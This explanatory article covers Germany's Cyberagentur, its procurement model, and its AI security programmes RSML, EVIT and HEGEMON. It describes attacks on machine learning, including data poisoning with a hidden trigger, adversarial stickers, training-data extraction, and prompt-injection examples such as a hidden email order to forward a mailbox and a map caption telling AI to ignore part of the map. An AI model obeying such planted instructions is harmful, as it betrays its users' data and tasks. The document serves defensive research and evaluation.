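# Artificial intelligence security research at Germany's Cyberagentur

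## What the Cyberagentur is and how it pays for AI research

The Agentur für Innovation in der Cybersicherheit GmbH, known as the Cyberagentur, is a company owned by the German federal government that pays universities, firms and research institutes for cybersecurity research. It is based in Halle (Saale) and does no research itself. Its task is to find technology that the armed forces, the police and other security authorities may need in ten to fifteen years. Its subjects include artificial intelligence, both as something attackers can subvert and as a tool for defenders.

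The federal government decided in 2018 to set up the agency, on the initiative of the interior and defence ministries, and founded it on 11 June 2020. The two ministries still share responsibility for it, so its mandate covers both internal security (police and domestic intelligence) and external security (the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces). According to the Cyberagentur's annual research report, *Jahresforschungsbericht 2025*, the German state often funds civil and military research separately and so pays twice. The agency therefore looks for questions whose answers have both civil and military uses.

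The federal government is the Cyberagentur's sole shareholder and only client. It reimburses the agency's costs and pays an agreed surcharge, according to the agency's *Jahresabschluss & Lagebericht 2024* (2025). Officials from the interior, defence and finance ministries sit on the supervisory board, along with two members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The government approves a research strategy, and the agency independently chooses programmes within the strategy's themes.

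According to the newest official figures, on its *About us* page, the Cyberagentur has 80 million euros a year for research programmes and 114 employees, and has awarded 14 programmes since its founding, with an average length of four to five years. Science|Business' *Inside Germany's digital sovereignty agency* gives a budget of 109 million euros for 2026, presumably including salaries and running costs. It also reports that staff numbers nearly doubled from the previous year, which does not fit the agency's own count of 100 people at the end of 2024. The agency's accounts for 2024 show only 30.9 million euros of bought-in services, up from 3.5 million in 2023. Part of the gap to 80 million is due to accounting, because the agency pays contractors in advance and carried much of that year's project spending over into 2025.

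### How pre-commercial procurement works

The Cyberagentur funds research mainly through pre-commercial procurement, in which the state buys research from several competing teams before any product exists. According to Science|Business, these competitions account for about 80 per cent of the budget and normally cost 20 to 50 million euros each.

The agency starts each programme from a need, and its "connectors" inside the military, the police and the intelligence services pass on ideas, which workshops and a scientific council then narrow down. The annual report names DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as a model, but the Cyberagentur's research director, Christian Hummert, told Science|Business that the two choose topics very differently. DARPA gives individual programme managers money and freedom. Hummert prefers a committee process, though he concedes it is slower and costs more.

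Once the topic is fixed, the agency publishes a call and holds a partnering event, where potential bidders learn what it wants and look for partners. It scheduled an online event of this kind for 1 December 2026, for a planned programme on updating and certifying safety-critical systems. Bidders then submit short concepts. The call sets the goal but leaves the approach fairly open, so two concepts for the same programme may have little in common technically. A jury assesses the concepts, and the agency signs parallel contracts with the best teams, typically six.

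Each contract covers one phase and has defined milestones. Agency staff meet each team online once a month and in person once a quarter. Each phase ends with a "quality gate", where the agency compares results, drops the weaker teams and commissions the others for the next phase. This normally continues until one team is left and receives the final award. The competition for robust and secure machine learning (RSML) entered its fourth phase in January 2026 with three consortia, according to Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire* (2026).

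In January 2026 the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) told the Green group in the Bundestag that the Cyberagentur had discontinued 26 projects within its programmes and completed five, but had never abandoned a whole programme. Some teams had missed milestones, and others had lost to competitors with better results or more convincing methods. The government added that competition seems to improve the quality of results, but it gave no measurements. In its own commentary, *Small inquiry*, the Cyberagentur presents the terminations as a means of control and already counts six completed projects.

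Some awards don't follow this pattern. In the programme on brain-computer interfaces, one start-up, Zander Laboratories, received the whole 30 million euros. The agency also holds yearly ideas competitions. Anyone can enter by sending two pages, and the winner gets 100,000 euros to develop the idea.

The Cyberagentur sets the research topic itself and buys the work as a service under procurement law. With a research grant, the applicant usually proposes the question and the funder contributes to the cost of answering it. The Austrian Interior Ministry's magazine also contrasts the agency with traditional funders because it sets its own topics. The Cyberagentur keeps part ownership of the intellectual property the work produces, which gives it a veto over use abroad. Some teams worry that this will put off venture capital investors, but Hummert says the prospect of German state contracts matters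 more to a start-up.

The procedure also differs from buying a product. A ministry buying laptops can specify what it wants, compare models and return any that do not work. No supplier can offer that for a quantum computer small enough to move around, on which the agency has spent 35 million euros across three teams.

The state therefore carries most of the scientific risk. A team that works through a phase properly and finds that its idea fails has still delivered the research it was hired for, though it loses the next contract. The phases limit the state's losses because the agency never has to fund a team that has fallen behind for the full programme. But the federal government covers the agency's costs, so the money spent on a failed approach is public.

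Lieutenant General Michael Vetter, who heads the defence ministry's department for innovation and cyber, defended this arrangement on 3 November 2026 at an event held alongside the government's Digital Summit. The Cyberagentur's *Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that he praised the agency for being able to examine topics that turn out to lead nowhere. He considers such a project a success because the ministry then knows whether the technology will matter. The argument is sound up to a point, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since a negative result is worth the money only if the team tested the idea well enough to rule it out.

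On the same panel, Sven Weizenegger, head of the Bundeswehr's Cyber Innovation Hub, said that however much developers produce, there will still be a problem if an organisation cannot absorb new technology. For a long time, the Cyberagentur's rules made this problem worse by limiting its work to levels 1 to 4 of the technology readiness scale. The scale runs from an observed principle at level 1, through a laboratory test at level 4, to a system proven in use at level 9. Under the strategy for 2026 to 2030, set out in the agency's *Strategy 2026-2030 sets a new benchmark*, it may go to level 5 or 6 where a programme needs it, which allows trials under realistic conditions. The strategy also makes the transfer of results to state bodies a binding part of the agency's mandate, but neither change obliges the Bundeswehr or the police to adopt anything.

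### Where AI appears in the four focus areas

The agency divides its research into four focus areas: Secure Society, Cybersecurity of Complex Systems, Key Technologies, and Trustworthy Technical Value Chains. The Cyberagentur's *Presentation Brief introduction* (2026) lists artificial intelligence under Key Technologies, alongside cryptology, quantum technologies and "emerging disruptive technologies". In practice, other focus areas also include AI research.

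The Cyberagentur's online programme list had 29 entries in late November 2026, of which 16 were in their project phase, six were out to tender and five were still in planning. Four of the 29 programmes require researchers to secure, test or examine AI itself. The last column of the table is a matter of judgement, because the short descriptions do not always make clear how much AI a programme involves.

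| Focus area | Entries | AI is what must be secured or examined | AI is a tool, a component or part of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Technologies | 11 | RSML (robust machine learning); HEGEMON (testing generative models); AI-as-OS (AI as an operating system) | Three entries on swarms of robots and other autonomous systems |
| Secure Society | 8 | FIS (forensics of AI systems) | Future cybercrime, including criminals' use of generative AI |
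| Cybersecurity of Complex Systems | 6 | None | Protection of critical infrastructure; defence against insiders, whom AI may help |
| Trustworthy Technical Value Chains | 3 | None | None evident |
| No area given | 1 | None | Detecting and countering the jamming of unmanned systems |

Much of the rest of the list covers quantum technology, cryptography, communications and biometrics. The list is also deliberately incomplete, since the agency keeps some projects secret. ATARA, a programme on what AI can infer from public data about attacks on infrastructure, has no entry of its own.

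### Four weaknesses of machine learning

Ordinary software usually fails because someone wrote a faulty instruction, which an engineer can find and correct. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and an attacker can exploit this without changing any code. Four kinds of attack come up repeatedly in the agency's AI programmes.

The fourth phase of RSML is about protecting the training process against attacks. One such attack is data poisoning, which means tampering with training data so that the trained model malfunctions. Suppose an army trains a model to recognise vehicles in drone photographs, and an intruder adds a few hundred pictures of tanks with a yellow square on the roof, each labelled "lorry". The model passes its tests because the test pictures contain no yellow squares. In the field, the model then labels any tank with a yellow square on its roof as a lorry.

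In forced misclassification, an attacker alters the input to a trained model. The training itself may have been flawless. The agency's annual report gives the example of a sticker on a traffic sign that makes a self-driving car misread the sign. A human driver would ignore the sticker, but the model responds to statistical patterns in the image, and an attacker with some knowledge of the model can calculate which small change will alter its classification.

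Language models are vulnerable to indirect instructions because they receive the user's request and the material to be processed as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell the two apart. For example, an official might ask an assistant program to summarise the morning's email, and one message might contain an order, in white letters on a white background, to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. If the assistant has access to the mail program, it may carry out the order.

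Attackers can extract training data from large models because the models memorise some of their training text word for word. If a police force trained a model on its case files, someone with ordinary access could type the first half of a sentence from a witness statement, and the model could complete it with the witness's name and address. Deleting the original file afterwards would not help, because the passage would still be stored in the model's parameters.

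### Other federal bodies

Several other federal institutions work on related problems, mostly over shorter timescales. The BSI (Federal Office for Information Security) is the civilian cybersecurity authority and deals with current systems and threats. ZITiS develops technical tools for the security authorities, for example to analyse seized devices. The Cyberagentur consults both, along with the police and the Bundeswehr, when it formulates its research questions, so they are more potential users of its results than competitors.

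The Cyber Innovation Hub belongs to the defence ministry. It looks for technology that start-ups can supply soon and tests early prototypes with the soldiers who would use them. According to the government's answer to the Greens, it had completed 101 projects since 2017 and dropped nine. The Cyberagentur's figure is five, and the gap mainly reflects the difference in task. Michael Domberg of the Cyberagentur said at the November event that the hub takes technology off the shelf today, while the agency's job is to make sure there is something on the shelf in fifteen years.

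In June 2026 the federal government announced that it would have an AI security institute set up. Rebekka Wiese (2026), in *Neues KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, reported that specialists welcomed the decision but that a decisive question remained open. If the institute tests AI models, its work will overlap with at least HEGEMON. The research ministry is also planning a cybersecurity research programme and wants to draw on the Cyberagentur's expertise. The Cyberagentur welcomed this and asked for clear responsibilities.

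### Criticism and the agency's replies

When the ministers Ursula von der Leyen and Horst Seehofer presented the agency, netzpolitik.org published a secret report in which the Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) questioned whether the agency made sense at all. The site's *Schlagwort* page on the Cyber Innovation Hub calls the report scathing. The auditors have since criticised federal cybersecurity as a whole. In *Cybersicherheit* (2025), a report to the Bundestag's budget committee, they demanded steering and structure, and heise online's *Federal Audit Office* quotes them on a "jungle of institutions and responsibilities".

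The Greens made a similar point in their parliamentary question, asking whether so many parallel structures were well coordinated and worth the money. The government declined to endorse the premise and called the agency's work an indispensable part of Germany's long-term security architecture. The agency put "indispensable" in the headline of its press release. However, the government owns the agency, and its answer offers little that an outsider could check. It classified the agency's funding figures, saying they could help an adversary infer future military capabilities. It cited an external evaluation of SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, but none of the Cyberagentur. It gave more detail on ethics, saying that the agency has a commission from which staff can demand an opinion on topics of grave ethical concern, and that the agency regularly requires accompanying ethical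 studies in its tenders.

The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, is friendlier to the agency. Its yearly report includes a chapter on security research, *Sicherheitsrelevante Forschung und Innovation* (2026). The commission recommends giving the agency more room to act quickly and letting it take follow-up projects to higher levels of maturity, according to the Cyberagentur's *EFI report recommends*. The agency took this as support for a "Freedom Act" that would loosen the rules on its decisions, contracts and funding. It also lobbies the federal government for such a law, even though that government owns it entirely. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists a planned innovation freedom law as the only legislation the agency lobbies on and gives its lobbying spending in 2025 as 90,001 to 100,000 euros.

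In its 2024 accounts, the agency acknowledges that other countries may reach results first and that rigid rules on intellectual property and liability, along with unpredictable federal budgets, hinder its work. It also sees a risk that nobody will notice its successes, because its programmes are not designed to produce quick ones, and it counters this with conferences, parliamentary events and a podcast. Science|Business thought it too early to judge whether the agency works, because a project takes about five years and a working system normally takes another five. The funded teams that the outlet contacted did not say what they thought of the process.

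## The competition for robust and secure machine learning

In spring 2023 the Cyberagentur opened a competition for ways to protect neural networks, the layered statistical models behind image recognition and chatbots, from attacks and unexpected inputs. The competition, Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML), was the agency's largest programme on AI security at the time, according to its call (Cyberagentur, 2023).

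The agency wants to find out whether anyone can demonstrate that a neural network is safe and robust, how far such a demonstration can go, and for which applications. According to the Cyberagentur's tender page, *Robust and Secure Machine Learning (RSML)*, the approaches must finally be shown to work in a real application for internal or external security. However, the work covers only levels 1 to 4 of the technology readiness scale, so the result will be a laboratory prototype.

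A model's outputs have to stay within defined limits even in bad conditions, such as poor visibility, a lost data connection or an attack. Security bodies increasingly use neural networks to evaluate drone footage, detect disinformation and assess tactical situations, but nobody can yet guarantee that attackers will not exploit the models' weaknesses. On its programme page, *Robust and Secure Machine Learning for Security and Defense-Relevant Systems (RSML)* (2023), the Cyberagentur considers it "uncertain whether and to what extent" the programme's aims "can be achieved at all".

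The Cyberagentur's *Jahresforschungsbericht 2024* (2024) attributes the state of the field partly to developers' priorities. Developers wanted a chatbot to talk about as many topics as possible, or a classifier to recognise as many test objects as possible, and often put provable security last.

### The five research areas

The agency divided the subject into five areas and let the teams choose their applications. The army's vehicle-recognition model illustrates most clearly what each area would have to deliver. An intruder had added images of tanks with yellow squares on their roofs, labelled "lorry", to the model's training data.

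For automated data quality assurance, a team needs software that finds incomplete, unrepresentative, badly labelled or manipulated examples without a person checking every picture. It would have to detect that some pictures labelled as lorries look like tanks, and that all of these have a yellow square.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a trained model has a stated property for every input in a stated range. A team might prove that slightly darkening a certain picture never changes the model's label from "tank" to "lorry".

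Hybrid models combine a neural network with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules that people can read. The network might detect tracks and a gun turret, and a rule would then forbid the label "lorry". An engineer can check the rule easily, but it helps only if the network has detected the tracks.

Secure embedding assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong. The surrounding system has to prevent those errors from causing harm, for instance by requiring a second sensor or an officer to confirm the identification.

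Verification over the whole life cycle has to connect the other four. A proof applies to one set of learned parameters and no longer holds after the model is retrained, so a team would need evidence that covers everything from data collection to daily operation and can be renewed after each update. The 2024 research report identifies systems that keep learning in use and training spread over several computers as two hard cases.

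### From eleven concepts to three teams

| Phase | Period | Teams | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From spring 2023 | 11 | Short concepts |
| 2 | Six months from about November 2023 | 5 | Detailed concepts |
| 3 | December 2024 to November 2025 | 3 | Securing the data |
| 4 | From about January 2026 | 3 | Securing the training process |
| 5 | Not announced | At most 3 | Not announced |
| 6 | From about the end of 2027 | 1 | Trial in a realistic test environment |

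The agency dated its call to 6 March 2023, but later said that phase 1 began in early April. The official notice appeared in the 70th issue of the EU's tender supplement that year. The supplement comes out on working days, so April is more likely.

The eleven short concepts ranged from software toolkits to hardware and new algorithms. According to the Cyberagentur's *Focus* (2023), jury members from the BSI and the armed forces helped choose the five teams for phase 2. The rest of the jury came from the agency's research staff. Daniel Gille, who leads RSML at the Cyberagentur, said this arrangement involved future users of the results from the beginning. The teams had six months to write their detailed concepts, and phase 3 began about a year after phase 2. The other six months presumably went on assessment and contracts.

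In January 2026 the Cyberagentur called the evaluation after phase 3 successful and moved all three teams on to phase 4, without publishing scores or reasons. All three may have done well, and their approaches differ enough that dropping one would have ended a line of research. But so far RSML has eliminated teams only on the basis of their written concepts, not on their research results. Another evaluation follows phase 4, and the agency will narrow the field then "if necessary".

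The timetable looks tight. The call described five phases over five years, but the agency now counts six. In late 2024 it expected the last phase to start in about three years, only a few months before the five years end in spring 2028, so either the final trial will be short or the programme will overrun. The agency has not published a topic for phase 5. Since phases 3 and 4 cover the data and the training, phase 5 may cover the finished model and the system around it.

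When phase 3 began, the Cyberagentur said it had set aside 25 million euros for phases 2 to 5, with phase 6 to be awarded afterwards. But in January 2026 it gave 25 million euros as the total for the whole programme. The first statement is more precise, so the second is probably a simplification, in which case phase 6 will cost extra. If all three teams stay until the end of phase 5 and each phase lasts a year, each team will receive less than 2.8 million euros per year.

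### What the three teams are building

One team is developing a modular toolkit for people who build machine-learning systems. It contains new metrics and a sequence of assessments that covers development from start to finish. Developers would measure the quality of the data and the model at each step, so they could discover problems before a final test.

Another team uses "red" AI agents to look for weaknesses in a system and "blue" agents to defend it. Each side's successes show the other what to improve. The agents also test the AI that protects the system, which is sensible because a defensive model has the same kinds of weakness as any other model. Some flaws may remain even when the agents can find no more.

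The remaining team is building a verification framework for complete applications. It begins with threat modelling, which means systematically listing who might attack a system, where and how. Users would use the framework through what the agency calls an "RSML Operations Center". The agency has not explained which properties the framework verifies or whether it uses mathematical proof, tests or both.

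When phase 3 began, the agency named critical infrastructure, situation centres and open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information) as the fields of application. It has not said which team works on which field.

The public record of RSML consists of descriptions of the work. The phase 3 results that the agency presented in January 2026 repeat almost word for word the plans it had announced a year earlier, changed to the past tense. It reported, for example, that a team had created a toolkit with new metrics, but gave no example of a metric and no figure for how much manipulated data the toolkit finds. Its announcements link to no papers or software from the programme.

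The agency also has not named the teams in those announcements or in its annual research reports for 2024 and 2025. It names the contractors in several other programmes, including those on critical infrastructure and brain-computer interfaces. Secrecy may be the reason. According to its slides, the Cyberagentur passes project results to the federal government and allows publication only where secrecy rules permit. The jury may therefore know much more than the public, which cannot tell whether the three approaches work.

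### What a proof about a neural network covers

A very small classifier is enough to show how formal verification works. Suppose it calculates a score from two inputs, a and b:

score = 2a − b + 0.5

It answers "tank" if the score is above zero. For a = 1 and b = 1, the score is 1.5.

Now suppose that noise or an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.2 in either direction. The worst case is a = 0.8 and b = 1.2. The lower a reduces the score by 0.4 and the higher b reduces it by 0.2, so the score falls to 0.9 and the answer is still "tank". This calculation covers every possible shift in the range, which testing cannot do because there are infinitely many. A shift of up to s reduces the score by at most 3s, so the proof holds for any shift below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the inputs 0.5 and 1.5 bring the score to zero.

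A deep network has many layers of such calculations, and its neurons commonly replace negative values with zero. The simplest way to extend the proof is to work out the lowest and highest value of each neuron and pass these ranges on to the next layer. Unfortunately, this loses information. Suppose a network calculates the same score in two steps:

u = a + b

v = a − 2b + 2.5

score = u + v − 2

With shifts of up to 0.2, u is at least 1.6 and v is at least 0.9, so this method gives a minimum score of 0.5. The true minimum is still 0.9. The method combines the lowest u, which requires a small b, with the lowest v, which requires a large b, and b cannot be both. It can therefore prove the answer stable only for shifts below 0.3, although the answer is stable up to 0.5. Over dozens of layers, such errors build up until the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

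Better methods track how the neurons depend on one another, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. An exact method has to consider two cases for each uncertain neuron, one where it outputs zero and one where it outputs a positive value. Each of these neurons can double the total number of cases, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast.

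Verification software has improved a lot since then, but it can still handle only networks of modest size. The test cases in the field's 2025 annual competition were mostly image classifiers and small control networks, far smaller than a large language model. The Cyberagentur's programme page, last revised in April 2026, still describes formal proofs of a model's behaviour as missing or insufficient.

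Even a perfect calculation proves only the property that someone has written down. It is easy to specify that no pixel changes by more than a small amount, but a sticker on a traffic sign changes a few pixels a lot, so the proof does not apply to it. Researchers can formulate separate properties for stickers, rotation or fog. The army would ideally like to prove that the model recognises every tank, but nobody can define a tank in terms of pixels, which is why the army trained a network.

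### Defending the training data and the training process

Proofs of this kind also do not protect against poisoned data, because they apply to the model as already trained. If the vehicle-recognition model has learned to classify tanks with yellow squares as lorries, a verifier might correctly prove that no small change to a picture of such a tank alters that classification, even though the classification is wrong.

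RSML therefore deals with the data in phase 3 and the training process in phase 4. Gille traces many later failures to training data that is incomplete, badly labelled or manipulated. The Cyberagentur's 2025 research report lists several general defences for generative models. Developers can check where data comes from, select relevant parts of large datasets and create artificial examples for rare cases. They can also combine several models, or train a model on manipulated inputs to make its predictions more stable. These measures make attacks harder, but most offer no guarantee.

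One defence limits how much poisoned training pictures can change the result. Developers divide the training pictures into, say, 100 groups, train a separate model on each group and let the models vote. If the software assigns each picture to a group by its content alone, one added picture can affect only one model and so only one vote. Suppose 70 models vote "tank" and 30 vote "lorry". An attacker who adds 19 poisoned pictures can change the result to 51 against 49 at most, so the answer is still "tank". With 20 there could be a tie. However, each model is trained on only a hundredth of the data and is usually less accurate.

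Such a guarantee is of little use for large language models. Training even one model is very expensive, and attackers can easily publish more than 19 web pages. Researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number hardly changed with model size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so it remained unclear whether more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant. But software that screens training data would have to find a few hundred documents among many millions.

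Phase 4 is meant to stop such attacks while the model is still learning. The agency's examples are manipulated data and poisoned training data, which sound much like the subject of phase 3. Securing the training process should also include controlling who can change the training program or the partly trained model, since someone who can do that doesn't need to poison data. The agency has not said whether the teams are working on such controls.

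### EVIT: proofs for ordinary hardware and software

The Cyberagentur also funds formal verification of conventional computer systems, where it is easier to state what the proof should show, through a programme called EVIT (ÖvIT in German, short for "ecosystem of trustworthy IT"). Its developers write down a security property, for instance that one program can never read another's memory, and then design the hardware and software so that they can prove the property holds. The proof rules out every flaw that would violate the property, but not flaws that nobody thought to exclude.

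The Cyberagentur (2025) awarded five contracts in this programme and, unlike in RSML, named the contractors:

- The Barkhausen Institut in Dresden leads a project to verify hardware and software within a single proof system.
- The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) leads PROTECT, which combines separately verified modules.
- Kry10, a start-up from New Zealand, is extending seL4, an operating-system core that already has a formal proof, so that it can run on several processor cores and accept updates during operation.
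- Plan-V in Munich also builds on seL4 and concentrates on automating the proofs.
- QBayLogic in the Netherlands is developing one language in which engineers can describe hardware, software and the connection between them.

PROTECT runs from December 2024 to December 2028 and costs about 9.15 million euros plus VAT, according to DFKI's *Schutz vor Cyberangriffen* (2025). That is about 2.3 million euros a year, in the same range as the rough estimate for an RSML team. DFKI's partners include RWTH Aachen, the universities of Kaiserslautern and Lübeck, and the companies Cryspen and LUBIS EDA. They are building a reference system around a RISC-V processor, an open design with no licence fees, and a virtual copy of the system to look for flaws early.

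One of their targets is a family of attacks that became known through Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, modern processors carry out some instructions before establishing whether they are needed, and discard the results if they are not. The discarded work can leave traces, for example in how long later memory accesses take, from which an attacker can work out secret data. A proof about the software alone would not rule out these attacks, so PROTECT also has to verify the hardware and the interface between the two. The partners intend to release their tools as open source where possible, which would let outsiders check the proofs.

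EVIT could help with the secure embedding of models, which is one part of the RSML problem. A verified operating system could stop a manipulated model from accessing files and controls that it has no permission to use, though it cannot make a classifier recognise a tank.

Even for ordinary systems, proofs take experienced specialists a long time. The agency said in its 2024 research report that nobody had yet verified complex hardware and software together. It expected the basic research to take five to ten years and to need a follow-up project after EVIT. It also suggested that the federal government could require provable security in the IT it buys, which would give suppliers a reason to use the results.

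## Testing generative models and AI-controlled operating systems

The EVIT teams can prove properties of their systems because they design them. German authorities lack this inside knowledge of most foundation models, which are large neural networks, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Private companies, mostly in the USA and China, train these models and usually no longer publish the data, training methods or architecture. In its advance notice to bidders, *Generativer Foundation Models im Sicherheitskontext (HEGEMON)* (2024), the Cyberagentur nevertheless considered it foreseeable that security bodies would adopt these models.

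Authorities can test a generative model even if they cannot inspect it. However, no comprehensive tests existed for security work when the agency opened its benchmark competition HEGEMON (Holistic Evaluation of Generative Foundation Models in a Security Context) in June 2025, according to the Cyberagentur's *Making ChatGPT & Co usable for security-relevant fields of application*. The agency gave the example of a soldier who has a chatbot summarise a long order. An error could send a unit to the wrong place, which is more serious than an error in the summary of a newspaper article.

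### Why free-form output is hard to score

A model that labels drone photographs is easy to score because testers know the correct label for each picture and can count how often the model gives it. When a generative model writes a report or draws a map, there is usually more than one good answer. The Cyberagentur concludes on its tender page, *Holistic Evaluation of Generative Foundation Models in the Security Context (HEGEMON)*, that complex generative tasks need qualitative assessment of several properties at once.

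The cheapest method is to compare the output word by word with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "The bridge can carry tanks", the wrong output "The bridge cannot carry tanks" matches it almost perfectly, while the correct output "Armoured vehicles can cross here" scores poorly. Experts would notice the difference, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree about what belongs in a good report. A second language model can mark the output quickly, but it also makes mistakes.

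The agency lists further problems that a single score would hide. Language models invent facts and sources, follow instructions an attacker has hidden in their input, repeat stereotypes from their training data, and need a lot of computing power. The agency calls an evaluation "holistic" if it measures such properties together.

### Four teams and three mapping tasks

The Cyberagentur chose geoinformation as the test field. By July 2024, it planned to include data from the Bundeswehr Geoinformation Centre, according to its *Analysing Foundation models in the security context* (2024). The call opened on 4 June 2025, and bidders had until 31 July to submit short concepts. Teams from the EU, Switzerland, NATO states and partners such as Japan could apply, but all four winning bids came from Germany.

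The Cyberagentur's *Four teams develop AI benchmarks and models for safety-critical applications* names the contractors: DFKI with the geodata company GAF AG, the software company dida Datenschmiede, the computer science institute InfAI, and Fraunhofer IIS, which specialises in integrated circuits. Experts from the Bundeswehr, ZITiS and the BSI helped select the teams. All four work on the same three tasks.

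For country reports, a model has to summarise security topics from many sources in a way that readers can follow and check. According to dida's *HEGEMON*, this work is still largely manual or only partly automated, which causes delays when time is short.

To produce vector maps, a model has to convert the pixels of aerial or satellite images into map data. A vector map stores a road as a line with coordinates and a type, so that software can calculate routes. dida is also working on simplifying detailed maps. It converts data from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, into an official German format for maps at a scale of 1:50,000, and shows central Leipzig as an example. dida considers map simplification largely unsolved, because the software has to leave out a lot of detail without breaking the connections between roads.

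The map chatbot answers questions about a map. In the agency's example, a user asks whether the map shows any medical facilities and what their coordinates are.

Each team submits its adapted models and its own benchmarks (tasks, test data and scoring rules). The models and benchmarks run under identical conditions on a separate platform, which the agency operates with the IT company GISA, and the results go onto a leaderboard. The tests take place after 9, 20 and 36 months. According to BidSonar's *IT Services for AI Benchmarking Competition* (2025), a copy of the tender for the platform, the agency decides in months 9 and 20 whether the competition continues.

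dida began work in November 2025, so the first test was due in about August 2026 and the last should follow in late 2028. By early December 2026, neither the agency nor the teams appeared to have published a result from the first test. The agency has also not announced a budget for HEGEMON, and the platform tender gave no contract value.

### What GenSeC measures beyond accuracy

DFKI and GAF call their project GenSeC. Conventional tests rely on a clear task, a known correct answer and honest input. DFKI's *Research Approach* starts from the premise that security staff often have none of these. Their sources may be incomplete, contradict one another or contain deliberate falsehoods. Several answers may be plausible but not equally useful. For instance, the shortest route to a hospital is a poor answer for a lorry driver if it crosses a weak bridge.

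The project is developing a benchmark for each HEGEMON task, as DFKI's *Benchmarks* sets out:

| Task | Quality of the result | Difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Country reports | Coherence, suitability for the context, factual reliability | Misleading or contradictory sources |
| Vector maps | Completeness, correct objects and connections, compliance with map standards | Different levels of detail |
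| Map chatbot | Correct understanding of where things are in relation to one another | Vague expressions and questions designed to mislead |

Another framework covers factuality, transparency and security for all three tasks. For factuality, the researchers examine how errors and fabrications arise, for example when someone has corrupted part of the data or the sources are in different languages. They also want to measure such errors reproducibly.

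To assess transparency, DFKI tests whether the model's explanation stays the same after small changes to the input. If an analyst corrects a typo in a question and the chatbot then gives the same answer but attributes it to a different source, the analyst has little reason to trust either explanation. The security tests include hidden instructions, manipulative questions and attempts to make the model reveal information.

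GenSeC is also building three working programs, one for each task. DFKI's *Demonstrators* describes them as research instruments, so the police or the army could not install them as they are.

dida, which works with the Bundeswehr University Munich, has chosen five criteria: technical performance, security, trustworthiness, cost, and strategy. The last includes whether Germany could operate and adapt a model without foreign infrastructure. A very accurate model could fail on this point alone. The agency has published no comparable details of the approaches taken by Fraunhofer IIS and InfAI.

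A hypothetical example, which does not use HEGEMON's own metric, shows why accuracy is not enough. If a map shows 8 medical facilities and a chatbot lists 7, of which 6 are right, the list includes one facility that is not on the map and leaves out two that are.

precision = 6/7 ≈ 0.86 (the share of listed facilities that are right)

recall = 6/8 = 0.75 (the share of real facilities that it found)

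F1 = 2 × 6 / (7 + 8) = 0.8 (a combination of the two)

The F1 score penalizes an invented hospital and a missed one equally. The invented one may be worse for an ambulance driver, but the missed one is certainly worse for an artillery officer who wants to avoid hitting hospitals.

None of the three numbers measures whether someone can mislead the chatbot. Suppose an attacker adds a small caption to the map with an instruction for AI programs to ignore everything north of the river. The chatbot then lists only 3 facilities, all of them correct. Precision rises to 1, but recall falls to 3/8 and F1 to about 0.55. Testers have to run both the clean and the altered map and compare the scores to detect this drop, and even then they learn only about the manipulations they tried. Formal verification would cover a whole range of inputs, but nobody can yet apply it to models of this size.

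### Rivals as examiners

According to the programme page *Holistic Evaluation of Generative Foundation Models in a Security Context (HEGEMON)* (2025), the Cyberagentur ranks every model on every benchmark and assesses the benchmarks separately. If each team submits one model and one benchmark per task, there are 16 model-benchmark pairs per task and 48 in total. In 36 of these pairs, the model and the benchmark come from different teams.

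This is an advantage over the usual practice, in which developers choose which test results to publish and prefer the flattering ones. A rival has a reason to look for weaknesses. A model that comes first on four independently written benchmarks is also a safer choice than one that has won a single test. Daniel Gille, who leads both HEGEMON and RSML, hopes that the teams will have to learn from one another to stay ahead, and that this will improve both the benchmarks and the models.

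Each team can still gain an unfair advantage by writing a benchmark that suits its own model. If one model scores 95 on its own team's benchmark and 60 on the other three, its average is about 69. It would beat a model that scores 67 on all four, even though the second model does better on the three benchmarks the first team did not write. The agency could leave out each team's score on its own benchmark, but it has not published how it combines the results.

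Weaknesses that all the models share are harder to deal with. A team that finds an attack that works on every model, including its own, does not rise in the ranking by adding it to its benchmark, and it falls if its own model suffers most. The teams may also adapt the same few freely available models, which would make shared weaknesses more likely. The agency plans red and blue teaming here too, and its separate assessment of the benchmarks could reward a team for exposing a flaw in its own model, if that assessment counts heavily enough.

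After the first test, the teams may also know their rivals' tasks well enough to train for them. New, secret test data in each round would reduce this problem.

The agency cites ChatGPT and Claude as examples of the opaque models it is worried about, but their developers do not offer the main models for download, so a platform that runs everything itself could not test them. The platform could instead send questions to the developers' servers, but then the test conditions would no longer be identical. The agency has not said whether the leaderboard will include such models.

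A good result on maps may also reveal little about how a model would perform on other security tasks. Maps are a sensible starting point because the answers can be checked: a hospital either is at a certain place or isn't. A police officer judging whether a threatening letter is serious has no such check. GenSeC's methods, such as testing with contradictory sources, could probably be transferred to police work, but a model's score for reading maps could not. Geodata was also not the largest gap in testing. *PANGAEA* (Marsocci, Jia and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a benchmark for geospatial foundation models, though it was not designed for security authorities.

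The agency acknowledges that every benchmark is "specific, finite and contextual", so the teams may find no adequate way to evaluate some systems. DFKI plans a white paper on the theoretical limits of benchmarking, which may be one of the more lasting results.

Foundation models change a lot in three years. The call used GPT-4o as its example, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations. The intervals between tests grow from 9 months to 11 and then 16. Models that the teams adapted in 2026 will be out of date by the final test unless the teams replace them. The benchmarks should last longer because anyone with access can run them on new models, but they are useful only while the tasks remain difficult and relevant. For example, a chatbot doesn't need to find hospitals on a picture of a map if it can search a database of them.

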